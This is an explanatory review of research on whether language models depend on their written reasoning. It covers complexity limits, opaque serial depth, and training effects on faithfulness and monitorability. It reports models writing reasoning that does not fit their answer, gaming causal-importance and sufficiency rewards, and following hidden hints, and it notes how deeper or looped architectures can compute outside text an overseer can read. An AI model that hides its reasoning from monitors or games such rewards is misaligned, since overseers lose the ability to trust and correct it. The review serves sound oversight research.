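Complexity theorists describe these limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. One run of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, corresponds to a circuit whose depth does not grow with the input's length. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when some of their gates can count and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length.

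Tracking five objects through a list of rearrangements is among the hardest problems in the class $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most theorists believe that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains problems outside the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for lists of every length without writing steps down. It can if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

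Their general result is

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1].$$

A fixed-depth transformer that writes about $T(n)$ tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with about $T(n)$ gates can solve for inputs of length $n$. This holds with fixed numerical precision and internal vectors whose size grows as $\log n$. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. The signal that marks a token's position also identifies the next gate and its inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the rest of the layer computes the output. The weights can differ for each input length, so the proof doesn't show that a single model works for all lengths.

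Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, ask how much writing it takes.

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most what a computer can solve with working memory of about $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | At least every task that takes one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
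| Up to some power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits on what a transformer can do require only that its numerical precision grows as $\log n$. To show what it can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume idealised attention that weighs all selected positions equally, positions that can't attend to themselves, and a modified normalisation step. They found no concrete reasoning problem for which $\log n$ steps would help. In the cups task, writing a few steps is therefore not a reliable substitute for keeping a full record.

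Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. One group had to predict the running result at every position of the question but couldn't write it down and read it back. This tested whether worked steps help only by telling the model more about the task. For most question lengths and model depths, this group did no better than guessing one of five numbers, while models that wrote down the running result learned the task. Both groups had the same information to learn from, so the benefit came from reading results back.

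### How much computation can stay unwritten?

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, but don't give a figure for any existing model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) supply one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into operations on at most two numbers, so that adding eight numbers takes three rounds. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through these operations that doesn't pass through text a person could read.

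For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their longest inputs, this depth is at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The true depths could be lower, because there might be a shallower way to arrange the same calculation. These figures also count individual arithmetic operations, many of which go into the large sums within a single layer, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean that the model could follow 11,662 swaps.

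Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the measure and give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, internal vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

A model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens (invented but ordinary values) has a depth of $32 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 2{,}624$. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open models in recent years, and that none of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000.

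This measure counts text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, even if later training garbled it. So although a low depth limits what a model can compute outside its text, people may still be unable to follow the text.

Changing the architecture can raise the limit much faster than scaling does. Some experimental models feed an internal vector back to the bottom layer in place of a token. In the example above, a thousand such steps would give a depth of about 2.6 million without producing any text for an overseer to read. "Looped" models, which run the same layers several times per token, multiply the depth by the number of loops. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this would still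 allow Astra to be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than theirs, though the cause is unclear.

### What the limits don't settle

These theorems imply that a model without written steps must fail on some sufficiently long input, but they don't specify how long or establish that it will fail on a particular question. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates this length for a bound by Chen and colleagues that doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the bound guarantees failure only for prompts of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

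A model of ordinary depth could in principle do a lot in one run. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves that some $d$-layer transformer can tell whether a route connects two points in any network of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ points. That is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a billion for 80. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

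*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to trained models by replacing the worst case with an average. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of a given size can reach on randomly drawn inputs. It proves that a model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling if its reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as filler. When the task is to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, the ceiling on long enough lists is almost exactly the guessing rate, one in 60. This result too must rest on the conjecture about $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$, since a fixed-depth circuit could solve the task if the conjecture were false.

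He and colleagues then trained small transformers to follow such lists without writing, using the running result at every position as a training target. Two-layer models tracked about the first 8 rearrangements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. These limits stayed roughly the same however long the list was. Models that wrote down every running result were always right on lists of up to 128 rearrangements, the longest tried.

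On lists that a model can't reliably solve in one run, a high score is strong evidence against rationalisation. He and colleagues prove that if some fixed-depth process could write texts like the model's from the question alone, the model's accuracy could exceed the ceiling by no more than the difference between the two sets of texts. A model that is nearly always right on a task with a ceiling of one in 60 can't have settled on its answers in one run and then written steps to fit them, so its steps must build on each other. The result doesn't show whether people can read those steps, or whether the steps include everything that influenced them.

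The same experiments also show that the training format can make a model depend on written steps that the task doesn't require. When He and colleagues replaced the text with filler, the four-layer models that had learned to write fell to chance even on lists of eight rearrangements, although models of that depth can follow about 30 without writing. They also fell to chance on a version of the task that, like the dial, only requires adding up, although models trained without written steps solved that version at the full length of 128.

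Other models wrote down running results only at regular intervals, and their accuracy stayed at chance. He and colleagues conclude that the text has to grow with the list. But text that records every second result also grows with the list, and a four-layer model can combine far more than two rearrangements in one run, so training probably failed to find a solution that the architecture allowed.

### Models need to write well before depth runs out

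Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models. He capped direct answers on these tests at 32 or 64 tokens, which leaves room for a brief calculation but not for long working. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 23% / 91% | 14% / 74% | 40% / 94% |
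| MATH (competition maths) | 17% / 84% | 5% / 63% | 32% / 87% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74% / 79% | 69% / 71% | 82% / 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 91% / 91% | 82% / 86% | 95% / 95% |

Written steps raised accuracy by more than 50 points on maths and by less than 5 on the other two tests. Accuracy without written steps also fell as problems required more steps, while accuracy with them barely changed. Kurtulush attributes this to the models' limited depth. But GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and these models have 28 to 64 layers. None of the theorems rules out such a model doing eight calculations in one run, so it is more likely that the models had never learned to do so.

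He and colleagues found a similar gap when they put the rearrangement task into words for Qwen3-32B. The model followed four rearrangements correctly 62% of the time with its full reasoning. Without the reasoning, accuracy was at most 3%, and equally low on the version that only requires addition. A model this size has more than enough layers for four steps.

Written steps can also help because they are easier to learn. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses a simplified learner that infers a rule by counting examples in its prompt. If every step follows the same rule, as with the cups, one worked list of ten swaps provides ten examples of that rule, while a list showing only the final order provides one example of a much more complicated rule. If each step follows a different rule, most of this advantage can disappear. A model may therefore depend on its text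 for a short task because it has learned the single step but not the whole sequence.

### How training can reduce the need

More training can close a gap that comes from learning. In 2024, Deng and colleagues published a method that trains a model on written steps and gradually removes them until the model answers directly. For the cups, the training examples might first contain all four orders, then three, then two, and finally only the last. The method can bring a model closer to the limit set by its layers, but Sheffield and colleagues note that it doesn't increase the depth of a run, and the trained model remains under the same limit, as He and colleagues point out.

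Models can also learn to answer directly when the text they write is useless. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models of 124 million parameters on synthetic maths problems, each with the correct answer but working from an unrelated problem. The models learned to write working that never fitted the question, yet they still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations and 82 to 96% of those with five to seven. At fifteen operations, accuracy fell to 20%, not far above the 15% a model would get by always answering zero, while models trained on the correct working still solved 98.8%. The models trained on unrelated working had therefore learned to calculate answers without help from the text only on the shorter problems.

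Extra tokens can help even when they carry no information. Wei et al. and Lanham et al. got no benefit from rows of dots, but Pfau et al. (2024) and Goyal et al. (2024) found that filler or pause tokens can reproduce some of the gains from reasoning. He et al. explain that each extra token gives the layers another position to work on in parallel, but doesn't bring a result back to the bottom layer. If a question asks whether any two numbers in a list add up to 100, each dot could provide room to check a different pair. Dots can't help a model follow a longer list of swaps, because each swap needs the result of the one before. An overseer who sees a row of dots can therefore assume that the model didn't carry out a long sequence of dependent steps there, but not that it computed nothing.

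Larger models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A study by He and colleagues tested open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 competition problems. With filler in place of the reasoning, accuracy ranged from 13% to 33%, and the largest model scored highest. But reasoning added 52 to 60 points at every size, so the share of problems that the models solved only with reasoning stayed about the same. In Kurtulush's results on GSM8K, the gain was smaller for the larger Qwen model, at 54 points compared with 68 for the smaller one. This may be partly because both models already scored above 90% with reasoning and had little room left to improve.

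Results on harder problems vary widely between models. On the AIME competition, Qwen3-32B solved no problems with an empty reasoning section, while the Gemini model in *Broken Chains* solved 67% with no reasoning. The figures come from different set-ups. Also, a model that does some of its working in the answer would score higher, even though it hasn't calculated everything in one run.

Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* measures the length of maths problem that a model can solve with 50% accuracy when it has to answer immediately. Length here means the time a person would need to solve the problem. The measure could be used to compare models over time. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, estimated the human times for a typical AIME contestant, so any errors in its estimates carry over to the result.

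### Choosing tasks that make the text necessary

A trainer who wants a model to use the reasoning it writes can choose tasks that the model can't do without writing. A list of 30 rearrangements would be long enough for the two-layer models that He and colleagues trained, but not for the eight-layer models, which can follow about 110 without writing. The same training set can therefore stop requiring written steps when a deeper model replaces the old one, or when the same model gets better at answering directly.

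The trainer also can't find this limit just by telling the model to answer directly, because the model may fail only from lack of practice. Training a copy to answer directly and finding the length at which it still fails would give a better estimate. That estimate may still be too low, since a different training method might get more out of the same layers.

Much of what people ask a model is closer to the exam questions in MMLU than to a list of 200 swaps. The models in Kurtulush's experiment did almost as well on MMLU without writing their steps down, so training on such questions probably does little to make a model use the reasoning it writes. A model that learns to use its written reasoning on harder tasks might also do so on these questions, but its limited depth doesn't guarantee this.

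A hard task forces a model to write out the long calculation, but not everything else that affects its answer. Copying an answer that a professor suggests in the prompt takes a single lookup, which any transformer can do in one forward pass. A model that has to write its steps to track 200 swaps can therefore still copy a wrong final order straight from the prompt.

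## Does rewarding correct answers teach a model to use its reasoning?

Rewarding correct answers should teach a model to use the reasoning it writes if it can't solve the task without writing. But a model that can do so gets the same reward whether or not it uses that reasoning. To see what happens in practice, Yu and colleagues trained small open models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers, and scored the written reasoning before and after training.

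### How the scores work

Their measure of causal dependence, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), extends early answering. After every token, they record how probable the model finds the answer that it gave after the full text. With $p_k$ for this probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ for its value after all $T$,

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

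"Bernoulli" means that each probability is treated as the chance of a single yes-or-no event, here that the model gives this particular answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, between two such chances is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from their midpoint. It is zero when the chances are equal and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

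Suppose a model adds 17, 25 and 38, and we cut its working at only four places.

| Text kept | Probability of 80 | Divergence from the final value |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Half | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| All of it | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is about 0.21 nats. If the probability were 0.9 after every cut, the score would be 0. CIR therefore measures how late the model settles on its answer. It doesn't measure whether 80 is correct or which sentences led the model to it.

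The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), comes from the test described earlier. Yu and colleagues delete exact matches for the answer, then have a second model, gpt-4o-mini, work out an answer from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. The text scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a text can score 1 with steps missing or by copying out the question. For example, "We need 17 + 25 + 38" shows no working, but the second model can still do the sum. A stricter version, SR−, therefore also deletes restatements of the question.

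### Results on forty puzzles

The main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to follow instructions but not to write out reasoning before every answer. The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a collection in which a program can check every answer. Yu and colleagues mostly chose types that the model could already solve some of the time, and trained it on 20,000 examples of each.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 of them. Puzzles that started with low scores tended to finish with them. On a puzzle that asks for a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the text could shrink to a list of the operations without carrying them out, even as accuracy improved. In another run, Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions, for a number-placing puzzle.

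To find out whether such texts contributed anything, the researchers repeated the training with the model answering directly. On puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, the direct version was 5 points more accurate on average. On the rest, reasoning first raised accuracy by 18 points. This supports the scores, since the text didn't help where they were low. But those puzzles may still need working that the model didn't know how to do.

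Outcome rewards didn't always have this effect. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The results also depended on model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most puzzles. Sufficiency generally improved for the 7-billion-parameter version, but causal importance stayed near zero on some puzzles. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

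Yu and colleagues present one text from the MATH run as an example of clearer, more detailed reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$, which is a tilted square with an area of 4.5. The text instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), most of which lies outside the region, and works out that its area is 4.5. The matching area may be a coincidence, or the model may already have had the answer and found a shape to fit it. A reader following the steps would reach 4.5 either way, so the text could easily pass the sufficiency test.

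Theorists have given reasons to expect both kinds of result. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that outcome rewards implicitly encourage correct reasoning. This should hold where correct steps make a correct answer more likely, which requires the answer to depend on those steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that the same rewards favour shortcuts whenever the training data allow them.

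Higher accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised certain models' maths scores using rewards that had little, no or even negative correlation with the correct answer. Training may mostly bring out abilities that such models already had.

### Showing the model useful working first

Yu and colleagues suspected that on some puzzles the model rarely produced useful reasoning, leaving reinforcement learning with little to reinforce. They picked eight puzzles on which both scores had ended near zero and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, explain solutions as if to a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to reproduce the explanations but not the final answers, then applied the usual reinforcement learning.

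| Expert explanations | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without explanations and reached roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets. So working could help with these puzzles, and the original runs scored low because the model had learned to answer without using it.

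Even two explanations changed how the later training went, though the reward was the same. That fits the suspicion that once useful reasoning appears in some of a model's attempts, those attempts will earn reward more often than the others.

Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from what the explanations taught about the puzzles, since a full solution contains its answer even if the training leaves out the final line. Training a copy of the model on the same 512 answers without the working would help show how much. The gain in causal importance may partly reflect habit. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write down every step came to depend on their text even for lists short enough to handle without it. Dependence from habit is still dependence, though it might not last through further training that rewards direct answers.

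### Putting the scores in the reward

The other remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues add one of the scores to the reward for a correct answer, $r_{\text{out}}$:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}.$$

To save computation, they cut the text only at every tenth of its length. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gave the best results. Each reward generally raised both scores, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. Three further runs with $\beta = 0.8$ also found similar final accuracy, although the model trained without the extra reward learned faster at first.

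A model could earn more of the causal-importance reward by delaying its answer. If the probability of 80 in the earlier table stayed at 0.1 until the last quarter of the text and then jumped to 0.9, the score would rise from 0.21 to 0.28. Reasoning that gradually makes 80 more likely therefore earns less than irrelevant text followed by "the answer is 80".

Yu and colleagues print a text in which a model trained with the causal-importance reward had to find how many swaps would make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. It wrote two long lists of unexplained numbers and concluded "The answer is: 557", a number in neither list. The answer probably did depend on the text, since nobody could have predicted 557 from the question, but the text showed no useful working. In another example, a model trained with one of the extra rewards converts 102202527 to binary and reports 16 ones. The binary number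 it wrote contains only eight, and the correct count is 17, so the 16 seems to have come from somewhere other than the written digits.

The sufficiency reward has a different loophole. Yu and colleagues' formula compares the second model's two answers with each other, but not with the trained model's answer. In one text from this training, the trained model adds two numbers in base 16, gets 0x45befea53, and then states "The answer is -0xa". With that final answer deleted, the second model might well report the sum both times, and the text would pass even though the trained model's stated answer doesn't match its working.

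The researchers checked whether models were earning the sufficiency reward by restating the question. SR− also rose, so restating can't explain the whole gain. They report no equivalent check for whether models were only holding back their answers. The causal-importance reward also raised sufficiency, which is some indirect evidence that they weren't, since deleting the held-back answers should have left little for the second model to follow. But the deletion removes only exact matches, so a grid of numbers in a different layout might survive it.

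A language model also judged that texts from models trained with the extra rewards more often contained concrete steps and explicit calculations. Its criteria didn't include correctness, so this doesn't rule out cases like the binary count. Plotting $p_k$ along each text would help, since a jump at the final line suggests delay and a gradual rise suggests that the working contributed. Changing an early number to see whether later steps change to match would also help.

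### When monitoring improves without a reward for it

Earlier studies found that reasoning often becomes easier to monitor early in outcome-reward training, even though monitorability is not rewarded. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) build on this finding in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths, code, science, instructions that a program can check, or mixtures of these, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format.

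They mostly used hint tests, in which a professor, leaked grading code or unauthorised access to the system suggests a wrong answer. The score follows OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. With $T$ for the share of hint-matching answers that the monitor detects and $R$ for the minimum share swayed, as before, it is

$$g = \min\left(1, \frac{T}{R}\right)\sqrt{N_0 N_1},$$

where $N_0$ is the share of responses without a hint that the monitor correctly clears, and $N_1$ is the same share for responses that had a hint and didn't follow it. The table averages the changes over both models on science, code and general-knowledge questions.

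| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column makes early training look more effective than it was, because it compares the best checkpoint with the starting model, and random fluctuation alone would usually produce some gain. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. For Qwen3-4B, training on science questions slightly lowered the score on science and lowered it much more on code. Training on instructions after 600 steps on the other data raised the highest score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. The relation between task performance and monitorability was weak and changed direction between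 tasks and models, so better task performance didn't cause the gains.

These gains don't necessarily mean that the models used their reasoning more. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability tended to be higher at checkpoints where the model's text was less varied, and where the model attended more to the prompt throughout and less to its reasoning while writing the answer. They warn that a model could score well by closely tracking its prompt while its reasoning had little effect on the answer. Attention is only a rough guide, because it shows where a model gathers information but not how the model uses it.

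Their other check suggests the opposite. They changed the conclusion at the end of a reasoning text and tested whether the answer followed it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability scores also followed altered conclusions more on most tasks. The link was less consistent for the smaller model. However, any two quantities that drift during training can correlate across checkpoints from the same few runs. The check also tests only the last line, so it is still unclear whether the models came to use the rest of their reasoning more.

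### Training for shorter reasoning

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers also train models to reason in fewer tokens. This training targets the length of the text but not its content. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this, training Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition maths.

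ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed limit during training, so a response that hasn't reached the correct answer by then earns nothing. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it. The group length penalty (GLP) rewards correct responses for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

Their faithfulness measure is how well the reasoning on one case predicts the model's answer on a similar case, such as a patient with the same details except for a higher genetic risk. With $a_{\text{no}}$ for a reader's accuracy without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ for its accuracy with it, the score is

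$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}.$$

Readers predicted 68.3% of the original Qwen3-8B's answers without its reasoning and 77.8% with it. The gain of 9.5 points is 30% of the 31.7 points between 68.3% and perfect prediction, which gives a score of 30%.

This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. The drop was largest for Olmo3-7B under L1, from 38% to about 21%. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score to 33%, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the drops. Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of them to less consistent answers. If a model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, a reader can't reliably predict its answer from any explanation.

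Before training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes almost entirely by glucose level, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a medium target, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but it diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose. The score on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

Inconsistent answers don't show whether a model used its reasoning. The answers might vary because the model writes a different argument each time and always follows it, or because it writes the same argument each time and then answers at random. To tell these apart, one would have to sample several answers from the same written reasoning.

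Lewis-Lim and colleagues also compare each trained model with its starting point rather than with a copy trained on the same maths without pressure on length, so some of the inconsistency may come from the maths training. ThinkPrune comes closest to such a copy because it puts no pressure on short responses. It caused the smallest losses, with no notable loss on two models and a loss of 3.5 points on the third.

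Monitorability declined less. When a user's views swayed an answer, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When a medical question included a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", most losses were 0.1 or less, but they exceeded 0.2 on all three models with L1's shortest target. For Qwen3-8B at that target, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the suggestion in 40% of the answers that matched it, up from 6%. For Qwen3-4B, the reasoning more often mentioned the colleagues but presented them as agreeing with a clinical argument.

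The amount by which training shortened the reasoning predicted these losses better than the final length did. Earlier results on length are mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect of a length penalty on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, monitorability was higher with a tighter length limit during training, averaging 0.36 at 4,096 tokens and 0.29 at 8,192. But in Yu and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, text length correlated positively with causal importance, at 0.7.

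### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Suppose a model writes "The professor guessed 90, so I'll go with 90" and then pads out its reasoning. A monitor will detect the professor's influence, and the hint test will give a high score. But the model settled on its answer in the first line, so causal importance will be close to zero. The earlier "17 + 25 = 52, 52 + 38 = 90", which never mentions the professor, will score low on the hint test but high on causal importance if the model needs both steps to reach 90. Training could raise either score while lowering the other.

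Harder problems seem to make answers depend more on the written reasoning but lower monitorability. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended more on the text when sums were harder, and Yu and colleagues found higher causal importance on the hardest MATH problems. Xiong and colleagues, however, found lower monitorability on harder test questions. Average monitorability was also lower after training on hard maths problems (0.21) than after training on easy ones (0.39). The model solved these hard problems in at most half of its attempts, and training on them also produced a weaker model, so a lack of successful attempts to learn from may explain part of the gap. Still, a trainer who picks hard problems to make the text necessary can't assume that the model will also become more likely to disclose hints.

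The studies also started with different models. Xiong and colleagues and Lewis-Lim and colleagues used models that had already learned to write long reasoning. The models in the puzzle experiments had not, and when Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on expert explanations, reinforcement learning raised causal importance too. The puzzles were also narrow, and the model could partly solve many of them without writing useful reasoning. On MATH, which is closer to the maths data in the other two studies, both of Yu and colleagues' scores rose without the initial fine-tuning. The results look much less contradictory when the starting models or the data are more alike.

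Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Xiong and colleagues sampled four responses per hinted question and kept the questions on which the hint appeared to have an effect. With so few samples, one chance match can look like an effect, so a gain of 0.06, as from the science data, is too small to conclude much from. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released a filtering method in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* to make such estimates more robust, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues use separate responses for choosing questions and for scoring them.

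No study here changes the measure, the data and the starting model one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. Running the causal-importance test on Xiong and colleagues' checkpoints would hold the data and the models fixed. It would show whether the answers also came to depend on the reasoning that became easier to monitor.

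## What happens when the answer may be drawn only from the written reasoning?

A model rewarded for correct answers can still answer directly from the question, without using the reasoning it writes. To prevent this, some researchers hide the question when the model answers, so the written reasoning must contain everything the model needs.

### Handing the working to a program, or splitting the question

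In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had ordinary software compute the answer instead of the language model. The model translates the question into a short program with comments, and the software runs it. For the sum 17 + 25 + 38, one line would add 17 and 25, the next would add 38 to the result, and the software would print 80. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this method solved 72.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 63.3% for ordinary written reasoning. When Codex had to state the answer itself after writing the program, accuracy fell by 50.8 points. Running the program guarantees that the answer depends on the code, but a comment can still be wrong without affecting the result. The model could also write a program that just prints 90 because a professor suggested it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that how the model arrives at its program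 remains opaque.

The method also needs a question that a program can express. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several facts, it scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary reasoning. Among the questions that only ordinary reasoning got right, syntax errors in the program caused 29% of the method's failures. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists two lasting weaknesses of such systems: small translation errors can ruin the result, and the translation can lose information the problem needs. The method in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) still has to loosen its logical constraints when a faulty translation leaves the solver without a unique answer.

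Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, kept everything in plain language but split each question into subquestions. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, their model asks when each band formed and answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question. The model then uses the collected facts to answer the original question. They used prompting alone, on a model related to Claude 1.3, and averaged the results over four sets of questions.

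| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes came from writing subquestions at all, whether or not the contexts were separate. Separating the contexts mainly reduced the influence of the user's suggestion, because a question about one band's founding date doesn't include that suggestion. But the prompt for the last step still contained the original question, so the model could still answer it directly without using the written reasoning. That may explain part of the 9.2 points.

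### Markovian training, step by step

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, close the path at the last step too, and train the model to work that way. In probability theory, a process is Markovian if its next state depends only on its present one. Here the answer depends only on the reasoning. Each round of training goes like this:

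1. The model reads a question and writes several different reasoning texts, each up to a fixed length.
2. The trainers remove the question. The same model reads each text by itself and computes how probable it finds the correct answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original model writes its own reasoning for the question and computes the same probability from that.
4. Each text earns a reward equal to the difference between the two log-probabilities.
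5. An update makes the texts with above-average rewards more probable.

With $z$ for the reasoning, $a$ for the correct answer, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, and $z'$ and $\pi'$ for the frozen copy's text and probabilities, the reward is

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid z) - \ln \pi'(a \mid z').$$

Suppose the model writes "17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 = 80" and gives 80 a probability of 0.9 from that text. If the frozen copy writes only "add the numbers one at a time" and gives 80 a probability of 0.01, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.01)$, or about 4.5. This reward is finer than a mark for a right or wrong answer, because a text that raises the probability of 80 from 0.01 to 0.1 earns credit even though the model would still usually answer wrongly.

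Before the update, the trainers take each text's reward, subtract the average reward for that question, and divide by the spread of those rewards. The frozen copy writes only one text per question, so all the model's texts for that question have the same baseline, and subtracting the average cancels it. The baseline shows how much the model has improved since training began, but it doesn't affect which texts the update favours.

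The same weights write the reasoning and read it, so the update has two parts. With $u_\theta(z \mid q)$ for the probability of writing $z$ after question $q$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R\,\nabla_\theta \ln u_\theta(z \mid q) + \nabla_\theta R\,\big].$$

The term with $\ln u_\theta$ makes texts that earn high rewards more probable, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The term $\nabla_\theta R$ makes the model better at getting the correct answer from a given text. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this second term because its reward comes from outside the model. Leaving out $\nabla_\theta R$ lowered accuracy on long sums from 98% to 81%, but raised accuracy on GSM8K from 57.1% to 62.2%.

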